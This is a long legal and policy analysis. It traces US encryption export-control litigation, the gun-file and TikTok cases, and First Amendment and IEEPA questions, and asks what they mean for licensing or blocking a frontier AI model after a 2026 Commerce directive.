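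At the end of 1996 the government let companies export encryption with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys, and in 1998 it dropped that condition. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had built a machine for about $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

Netscape also made a 128-bit browser for Americans, but it had to check who was downloading it. Many Americans took the weak international version to avoid the check. Anthropic ran into the same problem in June 2026, when it could not tell its American users from its other users.

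### Karn's floppy disk

Phil Karn, a Qualcomm engineer who sued on his own behalf, asked the State Department in February 1994 whether it controlled the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several strong ciphers. The department answered that the book was outside its jurisdiction. A week later Karn asked about exporting a floppy disk with the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a "defense article". In an explanation preserved by EFF, the department said that each listing was in its own file and that a user could easily compile it into a working program.

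Karn lost two appeals inside the department and sued in September 1995. Richey ruled against him the next March. Richey wrote that the arms export statute barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the munitions list, and he read the bar to cover the decision on the disk as well as the wording of the list. He could still hear the constitutional claims. He assumed that the First Amendment protected source code, but found that the government was concerned with what the disk did, not the ideas on it. He therefore applied a lenient test, which the rule passed. He also found it rational to treat the book differently, since Karn conceded that using the code from the printed page took more time and effort.

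Karn also argued that the rule protected nothing because the same ciphers were already on foreign websites. Richey refused to consider this argument, calling it a disagreement with the President's foreign policy judgment, and declined to examine how much the disk would harm national security.

Richey's reasoning helps the Commerce Department today more than anything else the courts wrote about encryption. A judge who followed it would find it irrelevant that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. But the ruling is a weak precedent because it came from a trial court, it rested partly on an arms statute that Commerce did not use against Anthropic, and the government changed the rules while Karn's appeal was pending.

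### The move to the Commerce list

In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Export Administration later became BIS. This encryption was no longer officially a weapon, but exporting it still required a license. Government lawyers wrote in a 2002 brief, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, that the new rules of December 30, 1996 "maintained largely the same export licensing policy".

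To keep the policy intact, Commerce had to treat encryption more strictly than other software, in ways Judge Betty Fletcher listed in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Other software needed no license if it was publicly available, came out of fundamental research, was already available from foreign sources, or contained only a little American content. Commerce removed all of these exemptions for encryption. For encryption software only, it also widened the definition of "export" to include putting a program on a website that people abroad could reach, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions to keep them out. Printed code stayed exempt, though the government reserved the right to control printouts that a machine could easily scan.

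These changes bear directly on whether chatting with a hosted model is an export. In 1996 officials wrote and published a new definition of "export" to cover websites, rather than claiming that the ordinary one already did, and they defended it in court. Commerce has written nothing similar for AI models. A critic of the June 2026 directive can therefore cite encryption as an example of the government writing a new definition when it wants to extend the term, while a supporter can point out that it did so within weeks.

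In January 1997 the D.C. Circuit sent Karn's case back to the trial court to consider whether judges could review decisions under the new rules (*Karn v. U.S. Department of State*, 1997). The Commerce Department also turned him down. Richey, the previous trial judge, had died in the meantime, and Karn reported in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (1999) that the new judge had granted him the evidentiary hearing that Richey never had.

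### Bernstein's four pages

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein designed an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it, its source code, and instructions in English for programming a computer to use it. The State Department told him he needed a license for all three, but after he sued, it decided the paper did not need one.

Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to mock the government's export rules, which controlled encryption but not hash functions. A hash function turns any input into a short fixed-length code. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd and showed how to turn a hash function into an encryption system. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until somebody added the hash function.

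Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Daniel Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech, in December that the arms export rules unconstitutionally restrained it, and in August 1997 that the Commerce Department's rules did too. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her by two votes to one.

Fletcher, writing for the majority, treated the license requirement as a prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. She objected that it applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials unlimited discretion, and lacked procedural safeguards. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", with no more specific standard to guide them. They had 90 days to decide, but that limit no longer applied if they referred an application to the President.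 Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

She also kept the ruling narrow, writing that much software is not expressive and that the panel took no position on object code. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He argued that the rule was aimed at conduct, because most people who receive encryption code want to use it, not discuss it, and that Bernstein should have challenged the rule only as it applied to him.

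The Ninth Circuit panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) is no longer binding. On September 30, 1999, the court voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The larger panel never heard the case.

### Junger's website

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show students how computers work. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department how it classified them. The department answered that four of the five programs needed a license, and that the first chapter of his textbook could be exported on paper but would need a license in electronic form if it contained the controlled code. He challenged the rules without applying for a license.

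The trial judge ruled against Junger in 1998, reasoning that people nearly always export encryption code for what it does. The Sixth Circuit reversed the ruling in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Chief Judge Boyce Martin wrote that a program's function matters only when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. National security can outweigh the right to speak, but the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule would directly reduce it. The export rules had changed three months earlier, so the judges sent the case back without applying that test.

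### The loosening of 2000

On January 14, 2000, Commerce let people post publicly available encryption source code without a license if they notified the government. It also allowed exports of retail encryption products of any key length to most countries after a one-time review. Karn agreed to let his case end as moot, without a ruling, but wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (Karn 2000) that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

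Bernstein thought the notification rules were still too burdensome and continued his suit. At a hearing in October 2002, Justice Department lawyer Anthony Coppolino told Patel that the government would not enforce several parts of the rules, according to a press release in McCullagh (2002), *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*. He said researchers working together at a conference did not have to email officials every time they changed an algorithm. Patel dismissed the case in 2003, after Bernstein had first asked the State Department about Snuffle in 1992, and told him he could come back if the government made a concrete threat to enforce the rules against him. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* lists the ground as lack of standing.

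| | Karn | Bernstein | Junger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he wanted to export | A disk with source code from a published textbook | A paper, source code and instructions for his own cipher | Teaching programs on his website |
| Best result for the government | Won at trial, 1996 | Appeals panel's ruling withdrawn, 1999 | Won at trial, 1998 |
| Best result for the plaintiff | Hearing on the evidence granted, 1999 | Rules held unconstitutional, 1996, 1997 and 1999 | Source code held to be protected speech, 2000 |
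| After the 2000 rules | Dismissed as moot | Dismissed in 2003 after promises not to enforce | Sent back to the trial court |

*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) accused the government of softening the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. Junger similarly described, in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*, a policy of promising not to enforce a law as written so that courts would dismiss the challenge.

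The accusation fits some of the changes better than others. Clinton announced the 1996 transfer three weeks before Patel's ruling on the arms rules, and it softened very little. The loosening of 2000 did rescue the government from a likely defeat, but software companies and many members of Congress had been pressing for it for years. Coppolino's promises in 2002 are the clearest example, since he made them to the judge who was about to rule. (The June 2026 directive also ended before any court had ruled on it.)

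Encryption still gets some special treatment. BIS defines export separately for controlled encryption software, and its definition includes posting the software online. But source code that anyone can obtain is not subject to the EAR, and neither are programs compiled from it. Since 2021, authors have had to notify BIS and the NSA only if the source code uses non-standard cryptography.

### What the controls achieved

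The controls did not keep strong encryption inside the United States for long. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers, so a foreign army or drug cartel that wanted one could buy it. The count does not show how good the products were or how many people bought them, so it can't prove that the controls had no effect. The controls may well have let the NSA read messages for some years that it would otherwise have missed, but outsiders can't check.

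Estimates of the cost to American companies varied widely. A group of computer manufacturers that wanted the controls lifted warned in the mid-1990s of up to $60 billion in lost revenue by 2000. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, which had filed a brief in support of Bernstein, put the cost at between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. The National Research Council, which had no commercial stake, suggested in its 1996 report *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* that the loss was at least a few hundred million dollars a year. The council's figure is easier to believe, though it was meant as a minimum. The council also heard from vendors who kept their complaints quiet because they depended on the officials who granted licenses.

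The weak ciphers did the most lasting damage. Programmers had built "export-grade" modes into the software that protects websites so that American servers could connect to foreign browsers. Nobody needed these modes after 2000, but many servers still accepted them in 2015, when researchers published two attacks that exploited them.

In the FREAK attack, someone who controls part of the network between a user and a website alters the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit RSA key, which a browser with a certain bug accepts. RSA relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, and in 2015 anyone could factor a 512-bit number on rented computers in a few hours for about $100. The attacker could then read or change the traffic. Many servers used the same weak key for days, so factoring it once exposed many visitors.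 Scans at the time found the flaw in more than a third of the sites whose certificates browsers trusted, and in about 12 percent of the million most popular sites that used encryption.

The Logjam attack did much the same to a different method of agreeing on keys, without needing a bug in the browser. David Adrian and colleagues found that 8.4 percent of the top million encrypted sites were vulnerable. Most of these sites used the same 512-bit prime number. After about a week of preparation on that prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute.

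The sites at risk included American ones, and the attackers could be anyone. A rule written to help the NSA read foreign messages still made Americans easier to spy on 15 years after the government dropped it.

### How far the comparison goes

Once PGP was on the internet, nobody could recall it because foreign users had their own copies. The government could only punish Zimmermann. Unlike with published code, a license requirement can stop people from using a hosted model, because the provider can switch it off in an evening, as Anthropic did in June. But this works only because customers never receive a copy, which is also the main reason to doubt that they receive an export. Open-weight models are much closer to Karn's disk, because foreign users keep their own copies.

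Encryption also mostly protects the person who uses it. Strong encryption protects a bank's customers from thieves and may make the NSA's work slightly harder, but it does not make those customers a threat to anyone else's computer. A model that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software is more dangerous, so the government has a better reason to control it than it had to control Snuffle.

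That difference is easy to exaggerate, because defenders use these models too, and Fable 5's new classifier blocks some of their ordinary debugging. In this sense Fable 5 is a little like an export-grade version of Mythos 5, because the company deliberately made Fable 5 weaker for people it can't vet. But this weakening is far easier to undo, because one company runs the servers and can update them overnight, whereas export-grade ciphers were on thousands of machines whose owners had forgotten about them.

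A frontier model is also much harder to make than a cipher. A student in any country could have written Snuffle's four pages, but very few companies can train something like Mythos 5, so an export control on it might work for months rather than not at all.

The court rulings apply least well to frontier AI models. Judges Fletcher and Martin protected source code as text that programmers write for each other to read. Nobody reads a file of model weights that way, and whether weights or a model's answers count as speech is a separate question. Martin's opinion is the only one of these appeals rulings on source code that still stands, and he did not say how courts should treat software that runs on someone else's server.

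### The request of December 2026

The older dispute over whether researchers may study and publish ways to break codes came back at the end of 2026. In July, Anthropic had published new attacks that its researchers developed with one of its models. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use.

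Later findings did concern systems in use. On December 3, after the NSA had publicly urged a move to new encryption standards, The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (summarized in Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

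Two days later the companies published a joint statement. Anthropic (2026) wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the new standards. Both companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Karn's argument about foreign websites, which Richey had refused to hear, was similar.

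Accounts of what officials asked for differ slightly. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration asked the labs to pause, that it was unclear whether all of them did, and that some officials feared China would steal the work. On December 8 the NSA said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. That statement could be true even if the agency had asked for a halt in one branch of mathematics. The companies' statement neither confirmed nor denied a request, but its defense of continued research would be odd if nobody had questioned that research.

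In 1977 an NSA employee warned researchers against publishing work they wanted to publish, whereas in 2026 the companies had already decided to keep their methods secret and the disagreement was about whether to continue the research. No report mentions an export control order, so compliance with the request seems to have been voluntary, as it was with the review of manuscripts in 1981. But a professor in 1981 could ignore the NSA and publish, while the companies had seen Commerce force two models offline in June. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without saying so publicly, and he likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

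Keeping the methods secret also gives Commerce more power over them. If the companies published their findings, the EAR would not cover them. Unpublished knowledge of how to break a widely used cipher could count as controlled technology, because the Commerce Control List has an entry for tools that defeat encryption, so a company might need a license before showing the work to a foreign member of its own research team.

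## Would licensing a model violate free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. A company that used it to challenge an export license requirement would have to show that the amendment covers what the government wants to license, and then that the government's reasons don't justify the restriction. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output counts as speech.

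The answer also depends on who makes the free speech claim. A court could rule differently for a developer that posts weights, a company that sells hosted access, a customer who reads the replies and a researcher who publishes a finding, because each is doing something different.

### The gun files

The modern case closest to posting a model's weights arose from files that Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted in 2012, which let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol. The State Department warned the company in May 2013 that it might have exported technical data without a license, and later decided that ITAR covered some of the files. Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The trial judge refused to let it publish while the case went on, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that decision without deciding whether the files were speech.

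The State Department settled in June 2018 and approved the files for release a month later. In January 2020 the government moved control of such files to the Commerce Department, though a lawsuit in Washington State delayed the change until May 2021. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (W.D. Tex. 2023), Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the company's remaining challenge as moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files, leaving the speech question undecided after almost eight years.

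Commerce's 2020 rule, however, keeps files for making a gun subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online, if they are ready to feed into a printer or machine tool. This was the second exception to the EAR's exclusion for published material, after encryption. Officials who wanted to require licenses for open-weight models would probably copy this exception.

In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give code for printing a gun to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun maker. Defense Distributed challenged the law, arguing that all code is speech. A three-judge panel of the Third Circuit rejected that argument in February 2026 in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent. She said judges should distinguish the two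 by looking at the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it conveys, if anything. Borrowing a law professor's example, she noted that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach someone how to rob a bank, but nobody has a right to do it. She added that laws against distributing ransomware do not automatically violate programmers' rights.

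The company lost because its complaint listed file formats without explaining what the files conveyed, and it had turned down a chance to add that explanation. The panel therefore never decided whether the gun files were speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) noted that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code.

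In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". The justices then told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). By late September, the Court had not said whether it would take the case.

### Are weights speech?

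An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though it calls the point contestable. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government needs a compelling reason and may restrict no more speech than that reason requires. Some developers also publish weights, as they would a paper, so that other researchers can study them.

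The usual reply to the free speech objection is that people don't read model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. Mark and Scher agree, and expect courts to protect training algorithms because engineers write them in Python and discuss them with colleagues. They note that nobody discusses a model's trillions of parameters one by one.

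Mark and Scher also compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in Bernstein's case. As the Third Circuit noted, however, the Ninth Circuit panel took no position on object code because it had no evidence of expressive uses, which weakens the comparison. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York presumed that the First Amendment covers even object code when one programmer passes it to another who can understand it. That court still upheld the law, a ban on software for unlocking DVDs, because Congress had targeted what the software did.

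Under the Third Circuit's test, the answer would depend on the model. A university group that posts a small model alongside a paper on how it learned could explain what it is communicating and to whom. A company that posts a coding model for businesses to run would find this harder, since most of its users run the model without ever examining its weights. Krause pointed out that courts have refused to protect aeronautical charts for a similar reason. Although a chart is full of information, a pilot uses it as a tool, like a compass. The weights of a frontier model seem more like the chart than like a book about flying.

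### Hosted access and replies

A company that sells hosted access doesn't hand over its weights, so its free speech claim has to rest on the model's replies. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies on a right to information and a right to editorial control. A company that decides what its chatbot will and won't say acts somewhat like an editor, and in 2024 the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) adds that the alternative, letting the government determine what AI may say, is clearly worse.

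The opposing view is that a model's replies are nobody's speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT telling a user that Paul is the best Beatle when the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree, which is hard to see as a message from one human to another. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's replies were speech.

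Readers may have a better claim than the company. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee requested it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read it, not those of the foreign publishers, so the author's identity mattered less. Mark and Scher call the listener's right perhaps the most compelling argument for protecting a model's replies, but doubt it is enough alone, because something can be heard without being speech. They put more weight on the user, who uses the model to express something.

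The reader's argument is harder to make against export controls because most of the readers are abroad, and foreign citizens outside the United States generally can't claim First Amendment rights. The Canadian developer in Toronto would have no case of her own, but the Canadian engineer in California could bring one because the amendment also protects foreigners who live in the country. Americans lost access in June too, but Commerce could answer that its letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving them in the United States.

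Some of what a frontier model does is also conduct rather than speech, such as breaking into a server, even if the model writes text to do it. But Mark and Scher concede that the line between speech and conduct is hard to draw, because today's models mostly produce text that a person reads or that software turns into actions. The same code could teach a student about a security flaw or be used to attack a hospital. A license requirement for the whole model restricts both uses.

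### Publishing what researchers find

Researchers who publish findings have a much stronger free speech claim than model developers, because a paper has an effect only when somebody reads it. An order forbidding publication in advance is the classic prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and lawyers have treated those words as the test ever since.

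One judge found that the government had met a standard like this, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had worked out from public sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone comes up with it. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article in March, reasoning that the information could lead to mass death, which would end free speech too. In September another Wisconsin paper, the Press Connection, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, the magazine ran the article, and no higher court ruled on Warren's decision.

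The case is of limited use to a government that wants to restrict a general-purpose model, because Warren blocked the publication of one document about one weapon, under a statute Congress had written for that weapon. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI. Mark and Scher also thought in 2025 that the government would struggle to meet the test without a demonstration of the harm AI could do. The weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 would give it a stronger argument, since officials could point to a particular flaw in something people use. But both companies kept their methods secret, so the government had no publication to stop.

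The law firm Stagg tested a similar question under the arms export rules (ITAR). It wanted to give talks about the rules using technical data from bookstores and libraries, some of which it would combine or modify, but two State Department notices worried the firm. In 2013 the department had written that people who combine public data for use on a weapon usually create a new data set that is not public. In 2015 it wrote that data released without authorization does not count as public. Stagg argued that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, since officials could refuse a license whenever they found it "otherwise advisable" and applicants had no ordinary court review.

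The firm lost an early motion in 2016, partly because it would not say which data it had in mind and the judge felt she had to assume the worst. The Second Circuit held in *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020) that ITAR did not require a license for the talks. That made the constitutional challenge moot, so the court never ruled on the "otherwise advisable" standard.

The decision helps AI companies somewhat, because a model that combines published facts into an answer nobody had written before is doing roughly what Stagg proposed to do. His examples, though, were meant to teach people the rules, not to help them build anything. Stagg's case also ended, like those of Karn, Bernstein and Defense Distributed, without a ruling on whether the government may require an export license before someone publishes.

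### The safeguards a license needs

A license requirement that covers speech is a prior restraint. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the June directive as setting a precedent that companies need the government's permission to release a frontier model. Courts accept some licensing of speech, but only with safeguards. In the leading case, from 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland system that let censors keep a film off the screen while its owner fought them in court, with no limit on how long that took.

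Mark and Scher take four requirements from that case and later ones, and the EAR does poorly on most of them.

| Safeguard | Ordinary EAR license | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | BIS publishes review policies, but many leave it wide discretion over national security | None for lifting the requirement |
| Prompt decision | 90 days, with a clock that stops while officials wait for information | Took effect at once, with no date for ending it |
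| Access to a judge | Congress exempted export decisions from ordinary court review, but judges can hear constitutional claims | The same |
| Government must justify a refusal | BIS gives reasons, but the exporter has to apply and wait | Commerce named a risk but gave no facts |

The Supreme Court has applied the last requirement less strictly to business licenses, where officials don't judge each film or book. Even so, if weights or replies were fully protected speech, the EAR would probably fail for much the same reasons the Ninth Circuit panel gave in Bernstein's case. Ninety days is also a long wait when developers release a new model every few months.

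The federal system for reviewing models before release might be even harder to defend. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had not published its framework as of October 2026, so even which models it covered was unclear. A court could hardly call an unpublished framework a clear standard. The government would probably answer that the framework is voluntary and therefore not a licensing requirement.

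### TikTok and national security

The government can more easily defend a content-neutral rule, meaning one that it can justify without reference to what people are saying. Such a rule faces only intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve an important government interest and not restrict much more speech than that interest requires. The 2002 Supreme Court decision that Mark and Scher cite still required standards to guide officials and effective court review, so they go too far when they write that a content-neutral rule needs no procedural safeguards.

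The best precedent for Commerce is *TikTok v. Garland*. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred the app from the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. They found the law content-neutral because Congress's purpose, stopping China from collecting data on 170 million American users, was unrelated to what the videos said. They also deferred to the government's judgment about a threat that lay mostly in the future.

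Congress also worried that China might secretly steer what users saw, a concern that is much harder to call content-neutral. The Court did not rely on that concern because it thought Congress would have passed the law over the data alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but thought it would survive strict scrutiny.

Commerce could make a similar argument about Mythos 5, since the department's stated concern was foreign military intelligence, not the views in the model's output. Lower courts have often accepted this kind of argument about software. In 2008, for example, a trial judge in Arizona let the prosecution of an engineer accused of exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions proceed, despite his objection that code is speech.

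However, Congress passed the TikTok law after years of investigation and negotiation with the company, while a single cabinet secretary issued the June directive three days after the models' release. The justices also stressed that their ruling was narrow. And the comparison does not work for rules about particular answers, such as a ban on a model explaining how to grow a pathogen. Such a rule depends on the content of the text, so a court could well apply strict scrutiny.

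The government can still win under that standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to groups on the US terrorist list, without requiring proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think this reasoning would support rules to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons. But the ban covered only help coordinated with the listed groups, leaving everyone free to speak independently. The decision would therefore support an order to close GRU accounts much better than an order that also covers Canada.

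Anthropic might have had a claim that did not depend on weights or replies being speech. The Third Circuit explained that in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on selling some prescription data, even assuming the data was a mere commodity, because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. If Commerce singled out Anthropic for its views, the letter could be unconstitutional even if Fable 5 is only a tool. Hegseth's approving comments would have been useful evidence of that motive. But Sacks denied any link to earlier disputes, and the jailbreak gave Commerce another explanation for acting.

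### Which controls are most exposed

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any regime for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because such a regime could survive whichever way the courts rule. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposes similar safeguards, though not only to protect speech. It wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

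Going by the film case, a weights license would need a published threshold and a short deadline, after which the developer could go ahead unless officials persuaded a judge to stop it. The deadline creates a risk, because if officials miss it and the developer posts the weights, no later ruling can bring them back. The risk is much smaller for a hosted model, which the provider can switch off if a court later sides with the government, but supporters of licensing worry most about open weights.

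Mark and Scher compare two broader policies. Under approval regulation, a developer would have to convince an agency that a model is safe before training or releasing it, much as aircraft makers do with the Federal Aviation Administration. Under research classification, the government would treat some AI findings as secret, as it does with nuclear research. They expect approval regulation to survive a speech challenge if it has the usual safeguards. Classification would have to pass the Pentagon Papers test whenever the government tried to block publication. An export license is closer to approval regulation, but BIS mainly decides who may receive an item and does not have to test whether it is safe.

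Licensing shipments of AI chips looks safest from a free speech challenge, because exporting a server isn't speech. A license for sending closed weights to a foreign cloud company is nearly as safe, since the recipient wants to run the file, not learn from it. The same goes for an order to cut off a named intelligence service. Blocking hosted access for every foreign person is riskier, mainly because some of them are inside the United States and read the replies. The outcome for controls on open weights is harder to predict while the gun case is before the Supreme Court. Rules about what a model may answer and orders not to publish research are the most vulnerable, because both restrict words that people read.

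Winning in court might not help a developer much, either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, predicts in *the once and future fable 5* that the government will work around, override or ignore court rulings on AI that it finds unacceptable. The encryption and gun cases suggest a milder outcome, in which officials change the rule or move it to another department before a court can issue a final ruling.

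## Could emergency sanctions powers be used instead?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions, covers services as well as goods, so the government would not have to show that a user abroad receives an export when she queries a hosted model. But Congress wrote exceptions into IEEPA to protect the exchange of information across borders, and in 2020 two judges relied on them to stop the government from banning TikTok.

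When the statute that preceded ECRA lapsed in 1994 and again in 2001, presidents used IEEPA to keep the Commerce Department's export rules in force. IEEPA was also the legal basis for the encryption rules that Bernstein and Junger challenged.

### Emergencies, property and foreign interests

To use IEEPA, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, the president may then block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest", as long as the person or the property is subject to US jurisdiction.

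A president can easily declare an emergency, and dozens are still in force, including one from 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis. The emergency President Obama declared in 2015 over hacking from abroad would fit a concern about foreign spies using Mythos 5.

The requirement of a foreign interest in property is also easier to meet than it sounds. The Treasury Department's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), defines property to include "services of any nature whatsoever" and contracts of any nature. A subscription is a contract for a service, so the accountant gains an interest in property when she signs up.

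IEEPA also refers to foreign nationals, whereas the June directive covered "foreign persons". A Canadian with a green card is still a Canadian national, so an IEEPA order could in principle cover permanent residents whom the directive did not cover. Treasury's sanctions rules usually treat permanent residents as Americans, though.

### The tariff ruling

In February 2026 the Supreme Court limited IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation, holding six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the statute does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had used that power to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits.

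Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress had listed nine verbs to describe the president's powers, none of which concerned raising money. If "regulate" were as broad as the main dissent suggested, the other eight verbs would be "wasted ink". Congress mentions duties expressly when it delegates the power to set them, and no president had found that power in IEEPA in almost 50 years. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax.

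This reasoning does little to protect an AI company from a ban. "Prohibit" is one of the nine verbs, and IEEPA applies it to exports. The Court also gave prohibiting transactions as an example of a proper use. IEEPA also lets the president act through licenses. So he could forbid foreign use of a model or require a license for it, but could not use IEEPA to tax it.

Another part of Roberts's opinion is more useful to a company. He wrote that a president who claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authorization from Congress, even in an emergency. Sanctions usually target a country, a group or a person, so an order cutting off every foreigner from one American company's product would look new. But only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part. Roberts also stressed that tariffs belong to Congress's power to tax, and he left open how far the same requirement applies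 to other powers over foreign affairs. The Court declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports.

### What Congress took away

IEEPA's exceptions are a bigger obstacle than the tariff ruling. Since 1977 the president has had no authority under IEEPA to regulate personal communications, "directly or indirectly", unless they transfer something of value. In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which added the same protection for the import and export of "information or informational materials". Officials had been seizing books and magazines from embargoed countries, and Treasury had limited how Americans could pay for informational materials from Cuba.

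In 1994 Congress extended the list of protected materials to newer media such as CD-ROMs and added the words "regardless of format or medium of transmission". According to the law's conference report, no embargo should restrict information that the First Amendment protects.

The Berman Amendment does not protect some exports that were controlled under two sections of the old export statute, or acts that the Espionage Act prohibits. Congress repealed those two sections when it passed ECRA, so it is unclear how much of the first exception survives. A government lawyer would probably argue that it now refers to ECRA's controls, and that reading could remove much of the amendment's protection from a model on BIS's control list.

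### The TikTok and WeChat bans

In August 2020 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to ban dealings with TikTok, citing the same worries about Chinese data collection and propaganda that later led Congress to act. Commerce barred American companies from offering the app in their stores, hosting it or carrying its traffic, but did not prohibit people from using it. These restrictions would have shut TikTok down in the United States by November 12.

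TikTok sued in Washington, and Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban on September 27, hours before it was due to start. The government had argued that the Espionage Act exception applied, but Nichols found it "not plausible" that users' films, photos and art fell under that law, as Axios' *Unsealed opinion* (2020) reported.

Three people who earned money from their TikTok videos brought a separate case, *Marland v. Trump* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all the prohibitions on October 30. Nichols did the same on December 7 in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

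The government mainly argued that it had regulated only deals between businesses and that any burden on users' videos was incidental. Both judges rejected this, but they understood the word "indirectly" differently. Beetlestone focused on the ban's effect. She wrote that before 1988 officials had routinely excused restrictions on books and films as side effects of trade measures, and that Congress added "indirectly" to stop them. She concluded that stopping TikTok's 100 million American users from exchanging videos was in no way a "tangential" effect.

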